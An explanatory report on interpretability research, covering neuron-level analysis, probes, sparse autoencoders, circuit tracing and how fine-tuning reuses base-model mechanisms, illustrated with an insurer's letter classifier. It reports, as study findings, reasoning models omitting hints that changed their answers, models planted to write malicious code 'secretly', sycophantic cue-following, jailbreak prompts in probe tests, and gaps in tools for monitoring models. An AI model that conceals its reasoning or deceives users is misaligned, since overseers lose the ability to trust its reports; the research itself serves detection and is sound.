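Goodfire published more systematic tests on 10 November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token.

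They first tested how many neurons matter at any one moment by setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero for each token. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%, so somebody trying to explain one step of the calculation could start with a small fraction of the neurons. The model may still need the others, because different neurons are strong on different tokens.

That fraction is larger than it first appears. The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) explains in a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, that Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, but also kept all of a shared expert that runs on every token. Counting the shared expert, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons. If one ranks all the neurons together instead, 12% are enough to stay within the same 2.9%. inneratom-ai also tested 23 models and found that larger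 ones need more neurons on each token, but a smaller share of their total. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons seemed selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. inneratom-ai has not checked whether this is true of Goodfire's model.

Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron when it is active and which later ones use its output, and sorted its activity into groups they call modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. Neurons with more than one mode had only a few. One neuron, for example, responds to Colorado but has a rare second mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

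Finally, they had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested whether the descriptions were any use.

- Given only the description, a model judged with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, compared with random text.
- Simulating the neuron's strong activations from its description recovered 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off, as a share of what could be recovered.
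- Text written from the description could make neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

The third result is the most impressive, because a vague or mistaken description probably wouldn't produce such text. The 95% figure is easier to achieve because random text rarely mentions any American state. A description of the Colorado neuron could pass this test even if it were wrong about whether the neuron also responds to Utah.

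A description that is 95% accurate can also produce many false alarms if the neuron is rarely active. Suppose a neuron fires strongly on 1,000 of the insurer's million letters, and its description is wrong for 5% of those letters and 5% of the rest. Staff who used the description to find the 1,000 letters would correctly pick out 950 and wrongly pick out 49,950 others.

### Evidence from other groups

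Several other groups have also found neurons more useful than is often assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons can describe a language model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features can. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate a feed-forward layer using a few learned features at a time. Many of the learned features closely matched single neurons, so in those cases training the transcoder had mostly reproduced neurons the model already had. For a typical feature of this kind, the neuron's activation separated tokens where the feature fired from tokens where it did not with a score of at least 0.977, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

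*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks at both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model about the size of the insurer's, is active on two seemingly unrelated prompts, one about a password-cracking tool and one asking who wrote the fourth Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John".

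Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. This doesn't show that 99% of neurons have one meaning, since a neuron could add one concept in one case and an unrelated concept in another. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, though those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

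*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still describes individual neurons as often polysemantic and recommends analysing the activations as a whole.

### The dispute over what counts as understood

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*.

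This is a serious problem for the 90% figure. If "one job with related offshoots" counts as one meaning, the figure depends on what the judge considers related, and a determined judge can usually find a connection. Tigges and colleagues offer a partial answer. They agree that the label "polysemantic" depends on what counts as a single concept, so they classify a neuron's activity by the circuits it takes part in and treat the similarity of the texts as secondary. They also test the descriptions on text, which can expose bad ones. But their method still needs a rule for when two patterns of connection belong to the same mode.

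The work is also very new. Head Topics quotes Steven Boykey Sidley, a visiting professor at Rhodes University in South Africa, who warns that Cammarata's findings have not been peer reviewed. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test the 90% claim independently.

Nanda also objects, Hindustan Times reports, that people may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they have seen all of it. For example, a neuron that recognises pointed objects might play a part in something dangerous when it fires together with one that represents socks.

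The insurer would face a milder version of this problem. If the Qwen3-32B estimates held for its model, nobody would understand 2 to 4% of the model's roughly 918,000 poles, or between 18,000 and 37,000. The insurer could not assume that these are unimportant. DeepMind (2018) deleted neurons from image-recognition networks and found that the easily interpretable ones mattered no more to performance than the confusing ones. Those networks were much older, and Tigges and colleagues found that the strongest activations in their model were both the most important and the easiest to describe. But this is a pattern across many neurons, and a neuron that is hard to describe could still determine how the model labels a particular letter.

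### From labelled neurons to behaviour

Labels for neurons are becoming easy to find. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* announced in November 2026 that the site had put 8.6 million neurons from nine models online, along with 1.3 million explanations from its community. A label describes what one neuron responds to, but the model's answer depends on how the neurons interact.

Suppose the insurer correctly labels two neurons, one for water inside a house and one for repairs already made. A later neuron subtracts the second activation from the first and raises the score for "urgent" if the result is positive. The flooded-kitchen letter mentions a plumber who came, failed to stop the leak and left. The repair neuron fires on the word "plumber" and cancels out the water neuron, so the letter goes into the routine pile. The insurer could not have predicted this from either label. To explain the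 mistake, it would also have to find the later neuron and see how it combines the other two.

The same search would be far larger in a real model. If 320 neurons mattered in each of 32 layers, a single token would involve 10,240 neurons, or about 52 million possible pairs. In most pairs, neither neuron would directly affect the other, but someone would have to find the pairs where one does, and some decisions depend on more than two neurons. Labels for feed-forward neurons also do not describe how attention moves information between tokens.

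Both sides accept that the connections between neurons still need explaining. Tigges and colleagues study circuits because a neuron's role depends on its connections, and Head Topics reports the objection that a full understanding has to explain how neurons combine into circuits. Cammarata calls his retrained InceptionV1 the first non-trivial network that he feels he mostly understands. He also claims that people can now understand most of the neurons in language models, but that is not enough to explain why a model put a particular letter in the wrong pile.

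## What current inspection tools recover and what they miss

Most newer inspection tools look for patterns that spread across many neurons, and some trace how one pattern produces another. A tool's account is unfaithful if it describes a computation that the network does not carry out, and incomplete if it leaves out something that affected the output. Suppose a tool reports that the word "plumber" lowered the urgency score of the flooded-kitchen letter. The report is faithful if the word had that effect, but it is still incomplete if it omits that the customer's polite tone lowered the score just as much.

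### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small classifier that someone trains on a model's activations. To find out whether its model registers injuries, the insurer could take 1,000 letters, mark the ones that mention an injury, and record the residual-stream vector h at one layer for each letter. It would then fit a list of weights w and a constant b so that

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

is close to 1 for the letters with an injury and close to 0 for the rest. The model itself stays as it was. With 4,096 entries in each vector, the probe has 4,097 adjustable numbers, which is enough to fit almost any labelling of 1,000 letters, including a random one. Only its accuracy on new letters means anything.

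Probes can do very well on new inputs. At Google DeepMind in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes on layer 20 of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model to detect harmful requests. The probes were nearly perfect on 3,850 test prompts from different sources. Some prompts used unfamiliar jailbreaks (wordings meant to get round a model's refusals), and others only looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous question.

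What a probe detects depends on its training examples. In the DeepMind data, the harmful and harmless prompts originally differed in small points of formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. A probe could have learned to detect those differences instead of harmfulness, so the researchers had to remove them. If most of the insurer's injury letters came from solicitors, its probe might learn to recognise legal letterheads.

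Even a probe that detects the right property shows only that the model contains the information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) lists as an open problem that probes find correlations rather than causes. The insurer's model might register every injury but never use that information to choose a label. A probe also covers only the property that somebody thought to look for.

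### Sparse autoencoders

With a sparse autoencoder, nobody has to name the property in advance. For an activation vector h, the autoencoder computes a list f of strengths, one for each feature it has learned, and a reconstruction ĥ:

f = ReLU(Eh + c), ĥ = Df + d.

In the basic version, training adjusts E, D, c and d to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths).

The squared distance is the reconstruction error, and the rest is a sparsity penalty. A higher λ favors fewer or weaker features, even if the error rises. Some versions replace the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) mostly allowed 32 active features at a time and gave the autoencoder 64 features for each dimension of the model. Researchers label features as they label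 neurons, from the text that activates each one most. With 64 features per dimension, they would have 262,144 to label at every layer of the insurer's model.

The penalty makes the autoencoder drop faint features. Suppose a feature has a direction of its own, with length 1, and a true strength of x. The autoencoder's best estimate of that strength, f, minimises (x − f)² + λf, which gives f = x − λ/2, or zero if x is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a feature of strength 1 is estimated at 0.8, and a feature of strength 0.15 is estimated at zero. Later layers of the model might still amplify the fainter feature and use it.

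A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct a model's activations well and still miss many of their features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four leading designs on synthetic data whose true features were known. Three of them explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features. Real activations may be easier or harder to decompose than this data, but nobody can check because the true features of a real language model are unknown.

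Smith and colleagues tested whether autoencoders were useful despite these problems by repeating their harmful-request test with classifiers that used only autoencoder features. A classifier using a single feature could not fit even the training prompts. One using about 20 features fit them and worked on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed about half of the gap. The team then gave autoencoder research a lower priority. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, also found that simple methods matched autoencoders on a range of tasks. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how promising results repeatedly disappeared once the researchers looked hard for a strong method to compare with.

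Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, replied that the DeepMind test did not measure what people thought it did. He argued that even a perfect list of the model's concepts might not help a classifier that can use only a few of them, because "harmful intent" as people define it may not be one of the model's concepts. This is a fair objection to the comparison with 20 features, but Smith and colleagues also trained an ordinary probe on the reconstruction ĥ. This probe could use every feature at once, yet it did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts than a probe on the original activations, so the autoencoder had probably discarded information that mattered.

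The features that autoencoders find also may not reflect what a model computes. Heap and colleagues took Pythia language models, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and replaced their trained weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread. They trained autoencoders on these randomized models, had a language model describe the features, and scored how well the descriptions identified the text that activated each feature. For the larger models, the scores were often close to those for the trained versions.

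A feature label that fits its examples is weak evidence that the model learned anything, because an autoencoder can find features with accurate labels even in a network with random weights. The word "pipe" always enters such a network as the same vector, and the random layers can turn that vector into another recognisable pattern. An autoencoder can find this pattern, and someone can accurately label it "the word pipe". Heap and colleagues found that features from the later layers of trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens, while those from random models mostly responded to one or a few, so a label that is just a word is particularly weak evidence of learning.

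### Tracing a circuit from Dallas to Austin

Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". It might first identify the state as Texas, or it might have memorised that Dallas and Austin go together. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* using circuit tracing, a method detailed in the companion paper *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025).

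The first step was to train a cross-layer transcoder, which learns to reproduce the outputs of all the feed-forward layers together, using a two-part loss like a sparse autoencoder's. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the reconstructed feed-forward output at that layer and every later one. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features.

They then ran the Dallas prompt and built a replacement for the model that works only on this prompt. It uses the transcoder's features in place of neurons and keeps the attention patterns (how much each position takes from each earlier one) fixed at the values the real model computed. They added an error term wherever the transcoder's output was wrong, so the replacement gives exactly the same answer as the model.

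With the attention patterns fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is the first feature's activation times a constant. If a Texas feature had an activation of 2 and the constant linking it to a "say Austin" feature were 0.6, it would add 1.2 to that feature's input. The full graph of these contributions can have millions of connections, so a program removes the less important ones. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explained. Researchers then group the remaining features by hand.

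In the finished graph, Dallas features activate Texas features, and the word "capital" activates features for saying the name of a capital. The Texas and capital features both push the model towards "Austin". The Dallas features also push it towards "Austin" without going through the Texas features.

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues checked it by changing activations in the real model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, hardly affected the "say a capital" features, and changed the model's answer to other state capitals. Swapping the Texas features for California ones, found using a prompt about Oakland, changed the answer to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses a Texas step, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not produce Sacramento.

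Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter. They estimate that even the successful graphs capture a small fraction of what the model does. The transcoder is also only a rough copy of the model without error terms to correct it, and nobody can interpret those terms. For a smaller 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder predicted the same next token as the real model on 50% of test prompts, after they had excluded the easiest ones.

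The method also does not explain why the model attends to one position and not another. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". In their graph, the word "National" has almost no influence on the answer. They suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, an effect the graph cannot show.

A transcoder can predict the right output using different steps from the model's own. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model with a known circuit, where the transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps. The sparsity penalty can encourage this, since a direct route may need fewer active features. In the Dallas example, the equivalent graph would omit Texas and connect "Dallas" and "capital" directly to "Austin". Evidence that this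 happens in real language models is preliminary.

### Words the model is ready to say

In July 2026, Anthropic published a cheaper way to read activations in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The method, called the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an activation tends to make the model say, either immediately or later on. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change in the activations affects the final layer, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J. For an activation h, the lens computes

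softmax(U × norm(Jh)),

where norm rescales the vector and U is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final vector into token scores. The result is a ranked list of words.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the middle layers gave "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the spider direction for the ant direction changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with a hidden step like this, these swaps produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

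These directions account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations, yet they have a large effect. In another experiment, the researchers split the model's representation of a concept into a part that the lens can read, with 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. They then tried to change which item the model said it was thinking of. Swapping the readable part put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. Explained variance is therefore an unreliable way to judge an autoencoder, because the unexplained part could be small and still matter a great deal.

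The lens also misses a lot, and what it finds may not matter for the task. While Sonnet read a passage in Spanish, the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens, and the researchers overwrote it with "French". When asked to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model then answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. A probe for "Spanish" would presumably have succeeded in both cases, even though the model used that representation in only one of them.

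When the researchers removed the strongest lens directions across a wide band of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model could still classify text as positive or negative about as well as before. The insurer's task of sorting letters into two groups looks more like judging sentiment than answering two-step questions, so the lens might show very little of how its model chooses a label. The researchers cannot yet predict which tasks use these directions, and they do not claim that monitoring these directions is enough to catch a model's bad behaviour.

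### Scores for the words in a letter

The customer with the flooded kitchen wants an explanation of a single label. Input-attribution methods score each word in the letter by its effect on the result. Saliency maps calculate these scores from gradients. LIME removes words at random, reruns the model on many altered copies and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. SHAP measures how much adding a word changes the output, averaged over the different sets of other words that could already be there.

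Some of these methods failed a basic check. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights of image-recognition models with random ones and recomputed the highlighting. Plain gradients gave a different picture, as they should. But guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back through the network, gave nearly the same picture as before. Its highlighting had looked convincing because it traced the outlines of objects, which it did whether or not the model had learned anything. Heap and colleagues' test of autoencoders is a version of the same check.

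*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that methods such as SHAP can do no better than random guessing at showing how a model would respond to a changed input. The proof assumes that the method is complete, meaning that its scores add up to the model's output minus its average output, and linear, meaning that adding two models together adds their scores. It also assumes that the model comes from a class flexible enough to bend in different ways near the input, as neural networks can.

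A small example shows why. Suppose a model looks only at how many days a customer has been without heating, and that letters mention one to nine days equally often. Here is the probability of "urgent" under two possible models:

| Days | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Model B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

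Both models average 0.5, and both give 0.7 for a letter that mentions seven days. Each model has only one input, so that input's score has to be 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 in both. But an eighth day raises the probability to 0.8 in Model A and lowers it to 0.4 in Model B. A claims manager who saw only the score of 0.2 would probably assume that more days always make a letter more urgent.

If the insurer knew its model was a simple weighted sum, this ambiguity would disappear and the theorem would not apply. The theorem also doesn't cover gradients, which are not complete in the required sense and would show which way the probability moves just after seven days. The simplest way to answer a specific question like this one, though, is to change "seven" to "eight" and run the letter through the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise found that querying the model repeatedly can beat more complicated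 attribution methods once the question is precisely defined.

### The model's written reasoning

Many language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, but that text can omit information that changed the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor thought the answer was A. In the cases where the hint changed the model's answer, the written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek's R1.

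The insurer could have the same problem. If a customer writes "your colleague told me this was urgent", that remark might determine the label even though the model's explanation covers only the leak.

The steps that a model writes down may still help it reach its answer. In the July 2026 experiments, removing the lens directions damaged Sonnet's answers to school maths problems much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly. The researchers interpret this as the model using the text to store intermediate results. But a model can follow a hint without any working, and it may not need written working to sort a letter either, which makes a written reason for the label less trustworthy than a worked sum. And if the insurer's model outputs "routine" before writing an explanation, the explanation cannot have caused the label.

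### When a search finds nothing

Suppose the insurer's engineers worry that the model tends to mark badly spelled letters as routine. They examine its activations on 1,000 letters with the tools above, find no sign of this, and conclude that the model has no such tendency. Their argument has four premises:

1. If the model had this tendency, it would take a form that the tools can detect.
2. It would be active on the letters, layers and positions that the engineers examined.
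3. The engineers would recognise it if they saw it.
4. They saw nothing of the kind.

Only the last of these is an observation. Each tool gives a reason to doubt that the tendency would take a detectable form:

| Tool | How the tendency could escape |
|---|---|
| Linear probe | The model encodes spelling in a way that a weighted sum cannot pick out |
| Sparse autoencoder | The spelling feature is faint and ends up in the reconstruction error |
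| Circuit tracing | Misspelled words change where the model attends |
| Jacobian lens | No single token names the tendency, or the model sorts letters without using the lens directions |

The 1,000 letters may also not include any in which spelling matters. If spelling affects the label only in an unusual kind of letter that makes up one in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none of them, even though about 100 will arrive over the year.

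The engineers might also not recognise what they found. They could see a feature labelled "informal writing" and move on, without noticing that the text that activates it is full of spelling mistakes. Anthropic's researchers found some lens readouts they could not interpret at all.

The engineers can draw this conclusion only if they know that every way spelling could affect a label would show up in their search and be recognisable. None of these tools guarantees this. An autoencoder's reconstruction omits part of the activations, and a traced circuit contains error terms that nobody can read, so the tendency could always be in one of those places. Nanda made a similar objection to the claims about readable neurons.

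A search that finds nothing is still evidence that a fault is absent, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often the search would find the fault if it existed. Say the engineers think there is a 20% chance that the model has the spelling problem, and their search never gives false alarms. Finding nothing lowers that probability to 11% if the search would catch a real problem half the time, and to about 1% if it would catch one 95% of the time.

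Researchers can estimate what share of faults the tools catch by planting faults in a model and checking whether the tools reveal them. Anthropic's researchers tried the lens on two models they had trained to behave badly. In one, which tended to write malicious code, the lens revealed the words "secretly" and "trick". But two successes are too few to estimate the share reliably, and planted faults may be easier to find than accidental ones.

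### What partial tools are good for

An incomplete tool can still show that something is present. Suppose the engineers suspect that the model labeled the flooded-kitchen letter "routine" because it treated the plumber's visit as a completed repair. They could suppress the features for completed repairs and run the letter again. If the label changed to "urgent", but stayed "routine" when they suppressed other features by the same amount, they would have good evidence that the completed-repair features affected this label, whatever else the tools had missed.

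Partial tools can also suggest problems that nobody had thought of. Peng, Movva and colleagues, in *Position*, argue that sparse autoencoders are better at discovering unknown concepts than at acting on known ones, which would explain why they did badly in tests that started from a known concept such as harmful intent. For example, an autoencoder led Smith and colleagues to the stray brackets in their data, though they think they could plausibly have found the brackets without it, given more time. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could also uncover misleading patterns of this sort.

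Marks thinks inspection tools are more valuable when people know about a problem but lack the data to isolate it. In one experiment, he and his colleagues started with a classifier that relied partly on gender to guess people's professions from their biographies. They removed the features that looked related to gender, without needing any examples labelled by gender. He admits that simply deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well, so the task was easier than they had thought.

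The insurer can test the effect of spelling just as simply, by correcting the mistakes in 500 letters, running both versions through the model and counting how many labels change. It would learn more from this than from searching the activations. But somebody has to suspect spelling first, and an autoencoder feature that is active on many of the misfiled letters might give them the idea.

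## What a tuned model inherits and what tuning changes by accident

The insurer chose the letters it tuned its model on, but it did not choose the base model's weights and cannot read what they already contained. The tuned model will inherit some of the base model's properties, which might include a tendency to treat letters in clumsy English as less serious. Tuning can also have unintended side effects, such as causing the model to stop refusing harmful requests. An engineer who could read the weights could look for both problems directly. Without that ability, the best guide is what researchers have learned about how tuning works inside a network.

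### What a training step changes

The arithmetic of a single layer goes some way towards explaining both. A layer multiplies its input vector x by a weight matrix W. After one training letter, plain gradient descent changes W by

ΔW = −η δxᵀ,

where η is the learning rate (the size of the step) and δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. For some other input z, the layer's output then changes by

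ΔW z = −η δ (x·z).

The change in the output for z depends on how much z overlaps with x. If x is (1, 0) and z is (0, 1), the overlap is zero and the output for z doesn't change. If z is (0.6, 0.8), its output moves 60% as far as the output for x, even if no one intended that change.

Tuning therefore tends to preserve the base model's behaviour on inputs that have little in common with claim letters, and to change it on inputs that share something with them. A real run takes thousands of steps through all 32 layers, and the insurer cannot tell by reading two texts how much their vectors overlap. So the formula explains why inheritance and side effects occur, but the insurer cannot use it to predict which inputs will be affected.

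### Wrappers around old abilities

*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) studied small models whose abilities were known in advance. Some were transformers compiled from explicit programs. Others were trained on strings generated by an artificial grammar, with tasks that included counting how often a given letter appeared.

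In the main experiment, the models learned to count a's in pre-training but saw very few examples of counting b's (0.1% of the counting examples in the most extreme version). Jain and colleagues then tuned them to count b's, using strings in which the b's often or always outnumbered the a's by exactly one. On such strings, a model can get the right answer by counting the a's and adding one.

The models with little training on b's seem to have done just that, since they did well only on test strings where the pattern held. Deleting 5 to 15 neurons made them count a's again and made them worse at the new task. The number of a's could still be recovered from their activations with a linear probe. Jain and colleagues call the small addition a wrapper because it changes what the model does with an old ability without removing that ability.

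They then tried to remove the ability to write plot twists from models that wrote children's stories, by tuning the models to leave twists out. After one version of this tuning, only 12% of the stories had a twist. Thirty steps of training on stories with twists raised that to 56%. A comparison model that had never seen twists in pre-training also started at 12%, but reached only 31% in the same number of steps. The tuning had mostly hidden the ability rather than removed it.

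The clearest wrappers appeared when the learning rate was a hundredth of the rate used in pre-training. A rate ten times higher sometimes altered the underlying computation as well. The models were very small and the tasks artificial, so the experiments show what tuning can do but are weaker evidence of how often it does so in a model of 8 billion parameters.

Something similar could happen with claim letters. The base model has learned from its training text to recognise anger, and customers with urgent problems are often angry. Tuning could add a wrapper that labels angry letters urgent, which would sort most of the old letters correctly but misclassify a polite letter about a flooded kitchen.

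### The same circuit with additions

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) found a related pattern in Llama-7B, a language model of ordinary size. They described the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q, ...") and asked the model to complete "Box F contains the". They traced the ability to 72 attention heads (the units that move information between positions). To test these heads alone, they replaced the output of every other head with its average.

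They then ran the same 72 heads in three tuned versions of the model. A random guess would be right 14% of the time.

| Model | Tuned on | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, 72 heads alone | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | (base model) | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, without LoRA | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

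Random sets of the same number of heads scored almost zero. In the two arithmetic models, the heads from the base model, after tuning, did better alone than the whole base model, so tuning had improved parts that were already there. Copying these heads' activations from a tuned model into the base model also improved the base model's answers.

But the original 72 heads do not account for everything the tuned models do. When Prakash and colleagues searched the arithmetic-tuned models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained those 72. Surprisingly, training on arithmetic also improved the tracking of objects in boxes, which was a welcome side effect.

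*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) describes a similar case in GPT-2 small. After the model was tuned on a task that requires choosing a larger number, its circuit for the task resembled the original one, and an attention head examined in detail worked as before.

Both studies chose tasks that the base model could already do reasonably well. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, objected that people usually tune a model because it does a task badly. They tuned models on five kinds of maths problem that the base models mostly got wrong, and mapped the circuit at each stage. The components stayed largely the same, but in the three tasks they report most fully, the connections between components changed two to three times as much as the components did. Some of this difference may come from their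 method, which kept the top-scoring 5% of connections, so a small change in score could move a connection in or out of the circuit. Still, the result suggests that tuning on a hard task can connect existing components in new ways as well as strengthen what is already there.

### Why the training method matters

The insurer uses supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers. Developers also use reinforcement learning, which lets the model produce its own answers and rewards the good ones. The evidence that training mostly reuses existing mechanisms is stronger for reinforcement learning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du and Tang, 2026) reports that steering existing features in the base model can alone recover about 80% of the performance gain from reinforcement learning.

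Supervised tuning seems to disturb a base model more than reinforcement learning does. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) reports that supervised tuning quickly introduces highly specialised features, whereas reinforcement learning largely preserves the base model's representations. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion after studying two faults, repetitive text and sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts). They identified the small set of directions in a model's activations associated with each fault and tracked those directions through further training. Supervised tuning moved them substantially, while reward-based training mostly left them in place and changed how often, or how strongly, the model used them.

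This result can be consistent with that of Jain and colleagues, who found wrappers after supervised tuning, because the measurements differ. Jain and colleagues tested whether an old ability was easy to recover. A model's representation of a behaviour could rotate a good deal during tuning, and the behaviour could still be easy to bring back with a few more training steps. So the insurer should expect supervised tuning to alter its model's internal representations, but should not take this as evidence that an unwanted ability has gone.

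### A habit that ordinary tuning switches on

Some unintended behaviors are partly inherited from the pre-trained model and partly a side effect of tuning. For example, a language model will often abandon a correct answer if the user says something like "I think the answer is B". In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) traced this behavior to a stage before the training that turns a model into an assistant, which many researchers have blamed for it.

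Researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a misleading cue. In three models, resetting eight attention heads to the values they had without the cue reversed 69% to 92% of the switches to the wrong answer, while resetting random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. The base models already followed cues in plain text, before any assistant training. When the researchers copied the base model's query and output weights for these heads into an assistant model, the assistant followed cues about as often as before, so assistant training had not stored the behavior in those weights.

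In chat format, however, most base models could barely answer the questions, so there were few correct answers for a cue to change. Gupta and colleagues tuned the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without cues. The resulting model still followed cues in chat at least as often as a model tuned on 939,000 examples. Its accuracy without cues was only about 50%, compared with 73% for the fully tuned model, so the two rates are less comparable than they look. But the same eight heads that mattered in Meta's own assistant model accounted for 54–73% of its switches, while random heads accounted for at most 3%.

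These heads contributed only modestly when models wrote free-form answers, but the insurer's model picks between two fixed labels, which is closer to a multiple-choice test. A customer who writes "your colleague told me this was urgent" supplies that kind of cue. If the old files contain plenty of these letters, and staff labelled them on their merits, tuning might teach the model to ignore the remark. With only a handful of examples, the base model's tendency to follow the cue could persist or even grow stronger.

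### Biases and planted behaviour that survive tuning

A pre-trained model's biases can persist after it is adapted to a new task, even when the new data have been deliberately balanced to remove them. Salman and colleagues found this in image classifiers in *When Does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022), both when they planted a misleading association during the original training and when the biases came from standard datasets such as ImageNet.

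The insurer could therefore balance its 2,000 held-out letters and all its training letters by region and writing style, and still end up with a model that responds to regional dialect. The size of this risk in language models is hard to estimate from results on image classifiers. But the risk has the same cause in both, which is that a model may be able to fit balanced data without changing how it responds to the bias on other inputs.

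Chen, Raj and colleagues (2024), in *On Catastrophic Inheritance of Large Foundation Models*, argue that such cases belong to a wider problem they call "catastrophic inheritance", in which flawed pre-training data harms performance on a later task. The data may be duplicated, mislabelled, unbalanced or abusive. In one study they cite, wrong labels in the pre-training data always hurt performance on unfamiliar inputs, but hurt it on familiar ones only when more than 10% of the data was noisy. Noise below that level would not affect the insurer's results on ordinary letters, but would worsen them on letters about unusual storm damage next winter.

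The position paper is better at showing that the problem exists than at measuring it. It says in one place that about half of tuned models inherit certain security weaknesses from their base model, and in another that tuned models inherit at least half of the weaknesses, which is a different claim. It also cites GPT-3.5's lower accuracy on medical questions in languages other than English as an example of inheritance. Unbalanced training data could plausibly cause that lower accuracy, but the example does not show a weakness passing from a base model to a tuned one.

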